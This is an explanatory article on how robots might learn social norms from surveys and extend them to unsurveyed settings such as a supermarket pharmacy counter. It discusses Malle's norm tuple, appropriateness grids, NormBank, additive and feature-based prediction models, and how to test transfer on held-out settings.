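# Extending surveyed social norms to settings no survey has covered

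## What do norm surveys record, and what do they leave out?

Social norms are shared rules for how to behave in a particular place or on a particular occasion, such as keeping your voice down in a library, joining the queue at a coffee bar, or letting passengers off the bus before you get on. Most are unwritten. People learn them over years of living among others, and notice at once when somebody breaks one. A robot hasn't learned them this way, so researchers have begun to collect the rules by survey. They ask members of a community what one should, may or must not do in a given setting, meaning a kind of place or occasion with its own expectations, and give the answers to the robot. The robot will eventually enter a setting that nobody asked about, and how well it can manage there depends partly on what the surveys captured.

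### The parts of a norm

Much of this work rests on a definition from the psychologist Bertram Malle's group at Brown University. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to do or not do something in a given context (their word for a setting), provided that enough members of the community demand this of each other and enough of them comply. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list of slots to fill:

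N := ⟨S, C, A, D^f, P⟩

S stands for the community, C for the context and A for the action. D is the deontic operator, which marks the action as something one should do (a prescription), may do (a permission) or must not do (a prohibition). The superscript f is its force, or how strongly people demand compliance, and P is prevalence, or how widely the community obeys. One proposed option puts type and force on a single scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. In an invented example, the rule against phone calls in a university library might have a D^f of −0.7 and a P of 0.9, meaning that the ban is firm but not absolute and nine people in ten obey it. Nobody knows such numbers exactly, so the robot can store a lower and an upper bound for each. A wide interval means there is little evidence.

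The demand condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people do it and expect it of everyone else. Norms are also more specific than values. Many different actions can serve ideals such as honesty and loyalty, in many settings, while a norm specifies an action in a context. For example, the instruction "respect privacy" gives a robot a value but doesn't specify whether the robot should lower its voice.

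Demand and prevalence usually rise and fall together, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that they can diverge. While a community's norms are changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer of them do. Nearly everyone may also follow a weak norm simply because doing so benefits them. In the same paper, a context consists of the space, the time, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role, so a word like "library" stands for several things at once.

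### Three ways of asking

The most open method is free listing. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, showed each of 119 people four of eight pictures of everyday scenes. A line of text gave the participant a role ("You are a farm worker doing this"), and the participant then had up to 60 seconds to type answers to a question such as "What are you supposed to do here?" Other participants listed what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do. The researchers merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "be silent", and counted how many people had given each.

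This gives a robot a list of actions ranked by how many people thought of them. In an earlier study of the same kind, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), participants listed these permissions for a library: reading (84%), studying (68%), sitting and checking out books (47% each), and using computers, learning and being quiet (32% each).

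The last figure means that two thirds of people didn't type silence as an answer for libraries, not that they think it is forbidden there. Gaps in a list are hardest to interpret for prohibitions, and Malle and colleagues explain why with the example of a beach. A beach that forbids nudity needs an explicit rule because some beaches permit it, but it needs no rule against murder, which no beach permits. An action missing from a list of prohibitions may therefore be harmless, or so plainly wrong that nobody thought to mention it, and a robot can't tell which from the list alone.

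In a recognition task, participants don't have to think of norms themselves, because the researcher supplies candidate actions and they answer yes or no. In the 2021 study, people saw a scene, a question such as "Are you forbidden to do this here?", and 14 actions one after another. Seven were actions that earlier participants had often listed for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal actions, which people had listed as norms for a different scene. For example, participants who saw the library were asked about running, which came from the jogging path. The robot gets an agreement rate for each action, the percentage of people who say that the norm applies. These rates can be far higher than the listing figures. When Sarathy and colleagues asked participants directly about the seven library permissions, they accepted them 99% of the time.

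In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues treat the agreement rate as an index of prevalence, which slightly overstates what it measures. The rate counts people who say that a rule holds, and some of them may regularly break it. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how strong the rule is. A survey could instead ask which term fits, from "suggested" up to "required" or from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", since people largely agree on how to order these terms.

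The third method is the behaviour-by-setting grid, in which people rate every behaviour on a list in every setting on a list. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) had 52 undergraduates judge 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) kept the 15 situations, lengthened the list to 37 behaviours and recruited 555 American adults online. They asked how appropriate each behaviour would be in settings such as a class, a bus or a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). To limit fatigue, each participant rated only ten behaviours in five situations, and the researchers pooled the answers. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* extends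 the design to 71 societies, with some cells blank because some countries did not allow some of the questions.

Here the robot gets an average appropriateness rating. In the American survey, reading scores 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*). Planning software can use a number more readily than a list, and no cell stays empty merely because people forgot to mention an action.

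Eriksson and colleagues chose behaviours that people can perform almost anywhere, which excludes checking out a book or handing over a prescription. They also left out clearly obligatory behaviours, so the grid has little information about what people must do, and a robot can't tell from a high rating whether a behaviour is required or merely allowed. Middling averages are ambiguous too. Writing at a job interview scores 4.94, perhaps because everyone is lukewarm about it, or perhaps because some raters pictured a candidate taking notes and others pictured one answering letters. A robot can't tell which without the spread of the ratings. Finally, appropriateness ratings concern how one ought to behave, as Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge, and leave the prevalence slot empty. None of the three methods involves observing whether people comply.

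### Counting the cells

Suppose one accepts these limits and only wants more coverage. Thirty-seven behaviours in 15 settings make 555 cells. This grid ignores roles, but a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant follow quite different norms, which is why Malle's group gave its participants a role to imagine. Four roles in each setting would bring the total to 2,220 cells. The American survey had about 40 ratings per cell, according to Strimling and colleagues. At that density, and with 50 cells per participant, the larger grid would take 88,800 ratings from 1,776 people. That would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could do it.

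The multiplication doesn't stop there, however. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, a large collection of norms written by crowdworkers, start from 129 settings with about 5.5 roles in each. The same 37 behaviours would then fill some 26,000 cells, and rating them would take more than a million judgements from about 21,000 people. Each further yes-or-no condition, such as whether a stranger is within earshot, doubles the total. In general, with B behaviours, K settings, R roles per setting and n such conditions,

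number of cells = B × K × R × 2^n

and ten conditions are enough to turn 26,000 cells into roughly 27 million. Ziems and colleagues call the space of contexts "combinatorially explosive", and they made no attempt to fill it. Their crowdworkers wrote contrasting examples instead.

Coverage is thin compared with those totals. The listing and recognition studies used eight scenes, all public: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. The grid's 15 situations include a bus, a church, an elevator, a bar and a football game. The two sets overlap at the restroom and hardly anywhere else, and neither includes a shop, a clinic or a kitchen. NormBank covers far more settings, 129 in all, but does not have a complete grid.

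The list of settings also has no natural end. Malle and colleagues note that norms differ between formal and informal restaurants, and between Asian and French ones. For a hospital robot, the 2020 paper distinguishes entering a patient's room when the patient is alone from entering when a doctor or visitor is there. If the owner knows in advance which building the robot will work in, it makes sense to survey that building's settings, read the staff manuals and interview the people concerned. Even then, Malle's group expects only a "Starting Norm Base", a first set of norms for users to correct.

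### A pharmacy counter in a supermarket

Suppose a robot has surveyed norms for libraries, clinics and kitchens, and its owner sends it to work at a pharmacy counter inside a supermarket. It correctly recognises where it is. A prescription is ready, and the customer is somewhere among the people waiting. May the robot say the customer's name and medicine aloud? The posting is realistic, since humanoid robots already work in convenience stores and pharmacies in Beijing, on duties that include retail service and sorting medicines, according to *AI機械人走出展場 進駐便利店藥房公園 實現商業化應用* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報).

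The three known settings have different norms. Library norms favour silence, though mainly for the sake of people who are reading, and people rarely read in a supermarket queue. In a busy kitchen it is normal to shout what is ready and whom it is for. Clinics fall in between. *Incidental Uses and Disclosures*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lets doctors' offices call out patients' names in waiting rooms so long as they limit what else they disclose. The robot could therefore cite a known setting to justify whispering everything, calling out only the name, or calling out the name and medicine together.

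A second piece of guidance, HHS's *Can health care providers engage in confidential conversations with other providers*, allows a pharmacist to discuss a prescription over the counter if staff take reasonable precautions such as lowering their voices, and accepts that this may be impracticable with a patient who is hard of hearing. The guidance shows what American privacy rules tolerate, but it doesn't settle the norm, which depends on what customers and staff demand of each other and actually do. Some evidence on this comes from *Utilization of community pharmacy space to enhance privacy* (Hattingh, Emmerton and colleagues, 2015), which reports interviews with 25 pharmacists and 55 customers in Perth, Australia. Both groups described difficulty keeping conversations private. Pharmacists singled out the counter, where some people queue to pay while others receive advice about their medicines.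 Staff coped by lowering their voices, moving to a quieter part of the shop or telephoning the customer. One pharmacist recalled trying to speak softly to a woman who couldn't hear her, with another customer standing close behind.

Hattingh and colleagues cite earlier Australian research that identified a need for more discretion in calling out patients' names. *Privacy in Community Pharmacies in Saudi Arabia* reports a similar problem, with 86.9% of respondents saying that others could overhear conversations. Demand for discretion seems strong and compliance patchy, which is the kind of gap between demand and prevalence that Malle, Bello and Scheutz had in mind. A robot that learned only by watching staff would copy their practice without learning of the demand for discretion.

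A reasonable person who had read all this would probably call the name and wait to mention the medicine quietly at the counter. Our robot has read none of it. The closest behaviour in the American grid is "talk", which averages 7.06 across the 15 situations, the third-highest score of the 37 behaviours. The robot would learn from that row that talking is nearly always welcome, but not what it may say. Adding more settings to the grid would not help here, because the relevant action isn't on the list of behaviours.

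For this robot the pharmacy is an unsurveyed setting, and predicting its norms from answers about other settings is called transfer. The robot could build up the norm from the setting's parts, since people already have expectations about pharmacists, customers, counters and medicines from other settings. It could also borrow the norms of the most similar known settings, presumably the clinic. A third method is to place the pharmacy in a hierarchy of settings, under health care or under shops, and apply the norms that hold for the whole branch. Or the robot could draw on general knowledge from outside the survey, either from a commonsense knowledge base such as NormBank or from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Strimling and colleagues asked a language model to estimate the average American rating for each of the 555 cells. These methods can give different answers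 even to this one question. Health care norms call for being discreet about what the customer is collecting, while in most shops nobody minds if a cashier names the goods out loud.

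## How well do the norms of known settings predict those of a new one?

The crudest form of transfer is to copy a norm from one setting to another. For example, if people may talk in a restaurant, the robot assumes that they may talk in a library. Two studies from Malle's group show how often copying fails, because they asked people about nonlocal actions (those listed for a different scene).

### Copying a norm from one scene to another

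Sarathy and colleagues used the recognition task to ask participants which actions were permitted in each of eight scenes. Some actions had been listed for that scene, while the "nonlocal" ones had been listed for other scenes. For the library, the nonlocal actions were eating (from the beach), walking (the cave), listening (the boardroom), filling boxes (the vegetable harvest), washing hands (the public bathroom), running (the jogging path) and talking (the restaurant). Participants accepted the scene's own actions 97.2% of the time and the nonlocal ones 66.1% of the time. If a robot applied every permission it knew to every new place, people would therefore disagree about a third of the time.

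The risk depends heavily on the new setting. Acceptance of nonlocal actions was 75% on the jogging path but only 43% in the library, and a robot starts without information on which of the two a new setting resembles. The 43% is also an average over very different actions, so it can't help the robot tell them apart. People clearly rejected running in the library but presumably minded walking much less.

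Malle and colleagues (2021) compared the three types of norm. The first column of figures below comes from free listing and gives the share of norms in a scene's top ten that appeared in no other scene's top ten. The other two columns come from the recognition task.

| Type of norm | Unique to one scene | Yes answers, local actions | Yes answers, nonlocal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 87.5% | 0.95 | 0.51 |
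| Permissions | 82.5% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Prohibitions | 48.8% | 0.83 | 0.68 |

When prescriptions that others had reported for one setting were copied to another, people agreed with them only half the time. Permissions transfer somewhat better, but a wrongly copied permission leads the robot to do something that people object to. Prohibitions transfer best. Agreement with them falls by 15 percentage points, compared with 44 for prescriptions, and a mistake usually means that the robot refrains from something harmless. It therefore seems sensible for a robot to copy prohibitions to a new setting and look for fresh evidence about what it should and may do there. But refraining can also do harm. A robot that applied a library's ban on loud talking at a pharmacy counter would be of no use to a customer who is hard of hearing.

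There is some reason to doubt the figure for prohibitions. Psychologists measure how well people tell two classes of things apart with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of yes answers to local actions, F is the rate for nonlocal ones, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people can't tell local actions from nonlocal ones. For permissions, Sarathy and colleagues' rates of 97.2% and 66.1% give 1.91 − 0.42 = 1.49. Malle and colleagues report 1.44 for prescriptions but only 0.50 for prohibitions, and conclude that people have difficulty telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones. Participants also took longer to confirm a local prohibition (about 1.5 seconds) than a local prescription (1.1 seconds). Some of the 0.68 may therefore come from people who were unsure and said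 yes, rather than from prohibitions that hold in both places.

The table also shows that the two methods give very different results. In an earlier count by Malle and colleagues, a prescription in one scene's top ten reappeared in an average of 0.125 other lists out of a possible seven. Taken literally, that means a prescription has less than a 2% chance of holding in any other given scene. But people who were asked directly said that nonlocal prescriptions applied about half the time.

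Free listing overstates how specific norms are to a setting because people don't list every norm they accept, as with being quiet in the library. A norm missing from another scene's list may still hold there, perhaps more weakly, or may have ranked eleventh when only the top ten were kept. The recognition task probably understates specificity, since participants leaned towards answering yes, more so for prescriptions than for prohibitions. The true rate at which norms carry over probably lies between the two results, nearer the recognition figure, because participants in that task were at least asked whether the norm applied.

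It is uncertain how far these numbers apply beyond the eight scenes. Malle and colleagues chose the scenes from a corpus of 40 and wanted them to be public, familiar and distinct from each other. A cave and a boardroom, for example, have little in common. More similar settings, such as a clinic and a dentist's surgery, probably share many more norms, so copying norms between them would probably be safer than the table suggests. The choice of actions, however, makes copying look safer than it is. The researchers left out nonlocal actions that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public bathroom, and reused ones that made sense in more scenes. If they had drawn nonlocal actions at random, people would surely have rejected more of them.

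### Behaviour, setting and interaction

The library and the jogging path differ in how much people may do there, and actions differ in how welcome they are anywhere. A simple model of appropriateness ratings separates these influences:

r = μ + behaviour effect + setting effect + interaction

Here r is the average rating of one behaviour in one setting, and μ is the average of the whole grid. The behaviour effect is the distance between a behaviour's own average and μ, and the setting effect is the same distance for a setting. The interaction is whatever these leave unexplained. An invented grid with three behaviours and three settings shows how it works:

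| | Library | Clinic | Kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Talking | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Reading | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The overall average rating is 6. Eating averages 1 point below that and the kitchen 2 points above it, so the first three terms predict 6 − 1 + 2 = 7 for eating in a kitchen. The actual rating is 9. The remaining 2 points are interaction, which has an obvious cause here because kitchens are for food.

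The robot arrives at the pharmacy, which has no column in the grid. It can still estimate μ and the behaviour effects from the known settings, but not the pharmacy's setting effect, which is a single number, or its interactions, one for each behaviour. Without further information, the best guess for all of these is zero, so the robot predicts each behaviour's average across the known settings. For eating, that average is 5. If people at the pharmacy say 3, the error is 2.

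Suppose they also give talking a 5 and reading a 7, where the averages predicted 6 and 7. The three errors are 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1. The pharmacy's average is 5, compared with a predicted average of 6, so its setting effect is −1. A robot given this effect would have predicted 4, 5 and 6, with errors of 1, 0 and 1. The mean error falls from 1 to two thirds, and the remaining error is all due to the interaction between behavior and setting.

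A handful of answers from the new setting is enough to estimate the setting effect, which is how strict people there are overall. One answer isn't enough. If the robot had asked only about eating, it would have attributed the whole 2-point gap to strictness and lowered its other predictions to 4 for talking and 5 for reading, which are less accurate, taken together, than its original predictions. Interactions take more answers to estimate because each behaviour has its own. Information about roles, similar settings or pharmacies in general is therefore useful mainly for predicting interactions.

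### How large each term is

The evidence suggests that interactions between behaviours and situations are large, so behaviour averages and a few questions asked in the new setting are probably not enough to predict its norms. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard attributed substantial proportions of the variance in ratings to behaviours, to situations and to the interaction between them. According to Eriksson and colleagues' summary of that study, differences between individual raters mattered less.

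Eriksson and colleagues' own American grid allows a rough estimate of the size of the interaction. They randomly divided their 15 situations into groups of seven and eight, averaged each behaviour's ratings within each group, and correlated the two sets of averages across the 37 behaviours. The correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 in four such splits and never fell below 0.71 in a hundred more. They take this as evidence that overall appropriateness is a property of the behaviour itself, regardless of which situations are sampled.

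The same correlations also contain information about the interaction. Setting effects can't lower them, because a setting effect moves all 37 behaviours up or down together. Apart from a little survey noise, only interaction can. Let B be the variance of the behaviour effects and I the variance of the interactions. If the situations are a random sample, then approximately

correlation = B / (B + I/7.5)

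since averaging over seven or eight situations divides the interaction's variance by about that number. A correlation of 0.92 implies that I is about 0.65 times B, and a correlation of 0.83 implies about 1.5 times B. In other words, the particular combination of behaviour and setting matters roughly as much as the behaviour. The published averages for the 37 behaviours have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which puts the standard deviation of the interactions somewhere between 1.3 and 1.9 points on the scale from 0 to 9. Even a robot that knew exactly how strict a new setting was would typically miss by that much.

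The high correlations are therefore less encouraging for a robot than they look. Seven settings predict the average of eight others well, but a robot enters one setting at a time, where the interactions don't cancel out. By the same calculation, a behaviour's average rating over 14 settings should correlate at only about 0.6 to 0.76 with its ratings in a fifteenth.

Some individual cells illustrate this. According to Strimling and colleagues, people rate running in one's own room at 5.15, while running averages about 2.3 across the other 14 situations. Drinking water gets 5.39 at a job interview and about 7.9 elsewhere. For kissing at the movies, however, the average elsewhere is almost exactly right (4.57 against 4.4). Across the ten such cells that Strimling and colleagues list, the behaviour's average elsewhere differs from the actual rating by a mean of 1.4 points. These are the cells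 that one language model misjudged most, not a random sample, but the figure is in line with the estimate above.

Settings can at least be ranked by strictness. *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness* (Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand, 2015) reports that in Price and Bouffard's data the strictest situations were job interviews and church services, and the loosest were one's own room and a public park. A behaviour's average across strict and loose settings will tend to be too lenient for the strict ones. Realo and colleagues also point out that people are more likely to censure deviations in strict settings, so a robot relying on averages would be too permissive mostly where people are most likely to object.

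A behaviour's average rating is most dependable near either end of the scale. Fighting averages 0.71 over the 15 situations, and no rating can go below 0, so there can be hardly any settings where people approve of it. People in a new setting could either approve or disapprove of behaviours that average near the middle.

People's reasons for disapproving of a behaviour also give a clue to which norms will carry over. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, participants chose what the main problem with a behaviour would be for someone who disapproved of it: that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it lacked sense. The behaviour alone left 9% of the variation in concerns about vulgarity unexplained, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. These figures describe the concerns, not the appropriateness ratings,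 but they suggest, as a rule of thumb, that people who object to something because it is vulgar will probably object to it in a new setting too. An objection to laughing out loud in a library depends on the presence of people trying to read, so it is a poor guide to settings without readers. The objection to announcing a customer's medicine presumably also depends on who is standing nearby.

### A fair test

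All this evidence is indirect. To find out how well a method predicts the norms of unsurveyed settings, a researcher has to hide some surveyed answers, have the method predict them, and compare the predictions with the real answers. The result depends heavily on which answers the researcher hides.

If she hides only the rating for eating in a clinic, the method can still use ratings of eating in other places and of other behaviours in clinics, so it can estimate every term of the model except one interaction. Deleting cells at random tests the same ability. A good score shows that the method can fill gaps in a survey, which is useful, but the robot arriving at the pharmacy has no ratings for that setting at all. To imitate this, she must hide every answer about a setting, making it a held-out setting. The method then has no direct data on the setting effect or on the setting's interactions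 with any of the behaviours.

Holding out a single setting can still be too easy a test. If the grid contains both a clinic and a dentist's surgery, the method can predict one largely by copying the other. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* grouped situations by how similarly people rated behaviours in them and found four clusters. It also grouped the behaviours and found that certain clusters of behaviour were uniquely appropriate in certain clusters of situation. Much of the interaction between behaviour and setting therefore seems to be shared within a cluster, so data on the other settings in a cluster give the method most of what it needs to predict the missing one. To test the method on a new kind of setting, the researcher has to hold out the entire cluster, and a method that predicts single held-out settings well could easily fail that test.

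Whether a setting counts as new also depends on how one setting is distinguished from another, and roboticists have no standard way of doing this. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, examined 58 robotics papers in which the term "social context" was prominent and found that only four defined it explicitly. One of the four equated it with the positions and velocities of the other agents. Elsewhere the term referred to a whole domain, such as health care. Under the first definition, the context changes whenever someone takes a step, whereas under the broader usage it stays the same even when the robot moves from a clinic to a pharmacy. A claim that a method "generalises to new contexts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers list the settings they held out and the similar ones they left in.

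Predicting the overall average for everything, about 4.3 in the American grid, is too easy to beat as a baseline. The behaviour's average across the known settings is a better one, because anyone with a survey can calculate it and it already captures a good deal. A method could achieve a respectable correlation with a whole grid just by reflecting that people prefer drinking water to fighting, and the same concern applies to language models, however accurate their predictions. The informative comparison is whether the method's predictions for the held-out column are closer to people's answers than the behaviour averages are.

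A common measure of closeness is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and surveyed ratings. It can't reach zero, because the survey's own averages are estimates. In the American grid, each cell has about 40 ratings, and the median standard error is 0.32 points. If the errors are roughly normal, a method that predicted the whole population's opinion perfectly would still miss the survey's averages by about 0.26 points, so an error of 0.3 would be close to the best attainable result. With ten raters per cell, that minimum error would rise to about 0.5 points, and a researcher who ignored it might blame the method for noise in the survey.

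A single error figure also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. People at the invented pharmacy rated eating at 3. Predictions of 5 and 1 are equally far off, but if the robot treats anything above 4.5 as permitted, only the prediction of 5 would make it wrongly permit eating. Researchers should therefore separately report the share of actions rejected by people in the held-out setting that the method permits. They should also report wrongly forbidden actions, because a method that forbids everything would avoid wrong permissions but leave the robot unable to work.

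The small number of settings limits how much a good result proves. The American grid contains well over 20,000 ratings, but they cover only 15 settings, and a held-out-setting test treats each setting as one trial. The 37 errors within a setting aren't independent. If a method misjudges how strict a job interview is, it will be wrong about eating, laughing and chewing gum there. Raising the number of ratings per cell from 40 to 400 would cut the standard error from 0.32 to 0.10, but it wouldn't add any settings.

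A clean record in a few held-out settings is weak evidence of safety. If a method made no serious mistake in any of 15 held-out settings, its failure rate in new settings could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit would be 31% with the eight scenes of Malle's group and about 2% with NormBank's 129 settings. These limits assume that the settings are a random sample of the places where robots will work, which is not true of any of the collections. A laboratory with money for more ratings would learn more about transfer by spending it on more settings, even if each cell became noisier.

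### Has anyone run such a test?

Tests that hold out whole settings are hard to find, and there may be none for the behaviour-by-setting grids. Eriksson and colleagues came close when they split the settings at random and compared one group with another, but they were checking how stable the behaviour averages are and did not predict the ratings of any single setting. Sarathy and colleagues and Malle and colleagues measured how well individual norms carry over between settings, but did not offer a method for predicting which ones will. The American data are public, so anyone could hide each of the 15 settings in turn and measure how far its ratings are from the behaviour averages across the other 14.

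The closest study in robotics is *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the idea that similar arrangements of people can call for different behaviour. Starting a conversation may be fine in a crowded living room but disruptive in a crowded office, where the crowd is probably a meeting. The study uses computer-generated pictures of the service robot Pepper, with 1,000 scenes in a home and 200 in each of five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. Human raters had judged how appropriate nine robot actions would be, including vacuuming, mopping, carrying warm food and starting a conversation.

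The model learns one environment at a time. It splits each picture into two images, one with the people and other agents masked out and one showing only them, then processes both and combines the results into nine appropriateness scores. Like the additive model, this separates the place from what is happening in it, but the final step lets the two interact. Karpinski and colleagues argue that the environment is part of what makes an action appropriate, and so they argue against the usual approach to transfer in computer vision, which looks for features that stay the same everywhere. In the additive model's terms, discarding the environment would remove both the setting effect and the interaction.

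Their method outperformed several existing ones. However, the model trains on human ratings from every environment it enters, so a robot at the pharmacy counter would first need people to rate scenes from the pharmacy. The model also keeps a sample of old examples so that it doesn't forget earlier environments, because the aim is reliable prediction across all those encountered so far. The same data could test prediction in new settings if the model were scored in each environment before training there. Holding out the hallway would test it on one more office space after four others. Holding out the home, the only environment that isn't an office, would be a harder test, but it would provide just one example of a new kind of setting.

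## Can a new setting's norms be worked out from its roles, objects and activities?

No one has surveyed the pharmacy counter, but most of its features also occur in other settings. Nurses handle medicines too, and strangers stand within earshot of each other in any queue. If surveys showed how much each feature raises or lowers the rating of a behaviour, the robot could add up the changes to predict the behaviour's rating at the counter.

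### Adding up features

A feature is a fact about a setting, such as who is there in what role, what they are doing, how noisy it is or whether strangers can overhear. In the simplest version each feature is either present or absent, and the predicted rating of behaviour b in setting s is

rating(b, s) = a_b + w_b1·x_s1 + w_b2·x_s2 + … + w_bJ·x_sJ

Each x is 1 if the setting has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The starting value a_b is behaviour b's rating in a setting with none of the J features, and the weight w_bj is the number of points that feature j adds to or subtracts from that rating. Each behaviour needs its own weights because a sleeping baby, for example, greatly affects the rating for singing but hardly changes the one for reading.

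An invented survey of three settings, on the usual scale from 0 to 9, shows how the robot would use this:

| | Kitchen | Coffee bar | Nurses' station | Pharmacy (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can overhear | no | yes | no | yes |
| Staff handle health matters | no | no | yes | yes |
| Eating | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Calling out what is ready and for whom | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The coffee bar differs from the kitchen only in having strangers, so strangers lower each behaviour's score by 1 point. The nurses' station differs from the kitchen only in dealing with health matters, which lower the score for eating by 5 points but for calling out by only 1. The pharmacy has both features, so the model predicts 9 − 1 − 5 = 3 for eating and 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 for calling out.

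The robot's prediction of 3 for eating matches the answer people gave at the invented pharmacy, although the robot asked none of them. In the additive model, a feature's average weight across all behaviours is its share of the setting effect, and the departures from that average are its share of the interactions. A feature model can therefore predict both the setting effect and the interactions, which a robot relying on behaviour averages has to set to zero.

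The 6 for calling out is surely much too high, since customers don't want strangers to hear about their medicines. The survey couldn't have shown this, because none of its three settings combines strangers with health matters.

Learning even a few weights also takes many settings, because each setting supplies only one equation for any one behaviour. Three settings are just enough for a starting value and two weights. The 15 situations of the American grid would be enough for at most 14 weights, with no situations left to check them against. A feature absent from every surveyed setting gets no weight, and features that always occur together can't be weighted separately. For example, if people sit down in every surveyed place where they need quiet, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether sitting or the need for quiet makes talking inappropriate. Real settings also differ in dozens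 of ways, unlike those in the table.

One remedy is to vary the features within a setting. A researcher can ask about the same library when full and when empty, or about a reader and a librarian, and so get several equations from one place.

### NormBank

Ziems and colleagues did this on a large scale. Their scheme for describing situations, SCENE (short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette), follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre in which people play parts before an audience. It has five elements:

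| Element | Examples | Entries in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | restaurant, bus, classroom | 129 |
| Environment | time of day, crowding, noise, country, house rules | 404 |
| Role | customer, server | 928 |
| Attribute | age, religion, medical condition | 578 |
| Behaviour | drinking alcohol, going on a date | open-ended |

The settings came from ConceptNet, a knowledge base of everyday concepts, and from a collection of film scenes. Ziems and colleagues listed the roles by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, openings such as "some roles at a casino" to complete. They generated behaviours in a similar way, and asked for some that people would not expect.

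Crowdworkers in the United States then received a setting and a behaviour, and supplied conditions under which people would find that behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient *and* is checking in. Drinking coffee in a cafe is expected of a customer but not of the barista on duty. Workers chose conditions from menus, could add their own, and could join them with "and" or "or". They produced about 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each. Earlier projects had mostly started from a story instead and asked which behaviour fitted it.

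Workers' use of the menus gives some idea of whether a list of features can ever be complete. About 94% of the conditions fitted somewhere in the scheme, and in 69% of cases the exact value was already on the menu. Workers typed in their own value for only 9% of roles, but for 59% of the other things the person might be doing at the time. It therefore seems feasible to list who may be present in a setting, but listing what they may be doing is much harder, and their behaviour often decides the norm in a library or a pharmacy.

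The three labels are of limited help to a robot because each one, in the notation of Malle's group, mixes demand with prevalence. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people are very likely to do. "Unexpected" covers what is forbidden or taboo, but also what people do very rarely. Doing a jigsaw puzzle at a bus stop would count as unexpected although nobody forbids it, and a robot that treated every unexpected behaviour as prohibited would avoid harmless behaviour needlessly. Ziems and colleagues chose this neutral vocabulary because they wanted to describe social life rather than give advice, and users of the data have to agree not to treat it as advice.

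### How well models learned from it

Ziems and colleagues trained three language models, small even for 2023, to choose the label for a behaviour given its setting and a set of conditions. The best, RoBERTa, was right 75.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of each label's cases that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, was 72.1.

In a second, reverse task, the model received the setting, behaviour and label and had to write conditions that would make the label true. Human judges accepted as correct 46% of the situations written by BART, the best of the trained models. They accepted only 55% of those written by the crowdworkers and 61% of those written by a version of GPT-3 that had seen only a few examples.

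The comparison favored the models, which appeared to match the crowdworkers but had an easier job. The crowdworkers' instructions and pay encouraged unusual, detailed situations, and unusual situations are easier to dispute. Theirs had 2.7 conditions on average, against 1.6 for BART's. Ziems and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's answers were more often correct because they were more conventional. GPT-3 also made odd mistakes. Asked when drinking milk on an athletic field would be unexpected, it gave a muddled answer about coaches, hydration and warm weather, while BART correctly specified athletes in the middle of playing.

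The 55% also affects how to read RoBERTa's 75.4%, which measures agreement with labels that individual crowdworkers wrote. Judges would have rejected many of those labels. Some disputes reflect different backgrounds. One worker who evidently knew a Cambodian New Year custom of honouring one's ancestors marked it as normal, and another who didn't know it marked it as unexpected. A model can't agree with both, so a perfect score was impossible, and a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that the model predicts what a community thinks any better.

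Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are out of date. Updated scores on the same test are hard to find, and later researchers have been more interested in reusing the design. *NormBank* inspired *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (2024), a collection of Iranian norms whose labels can change with a person's demographic features or with the environment. This project divided the work differently. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the norms and their conditions for a list of environments that included mosques, and three native Farsi speakers reviewed and edited them. This is much cheaper than having people write everything, but any feature the model omits will be missing unless an editor notices.

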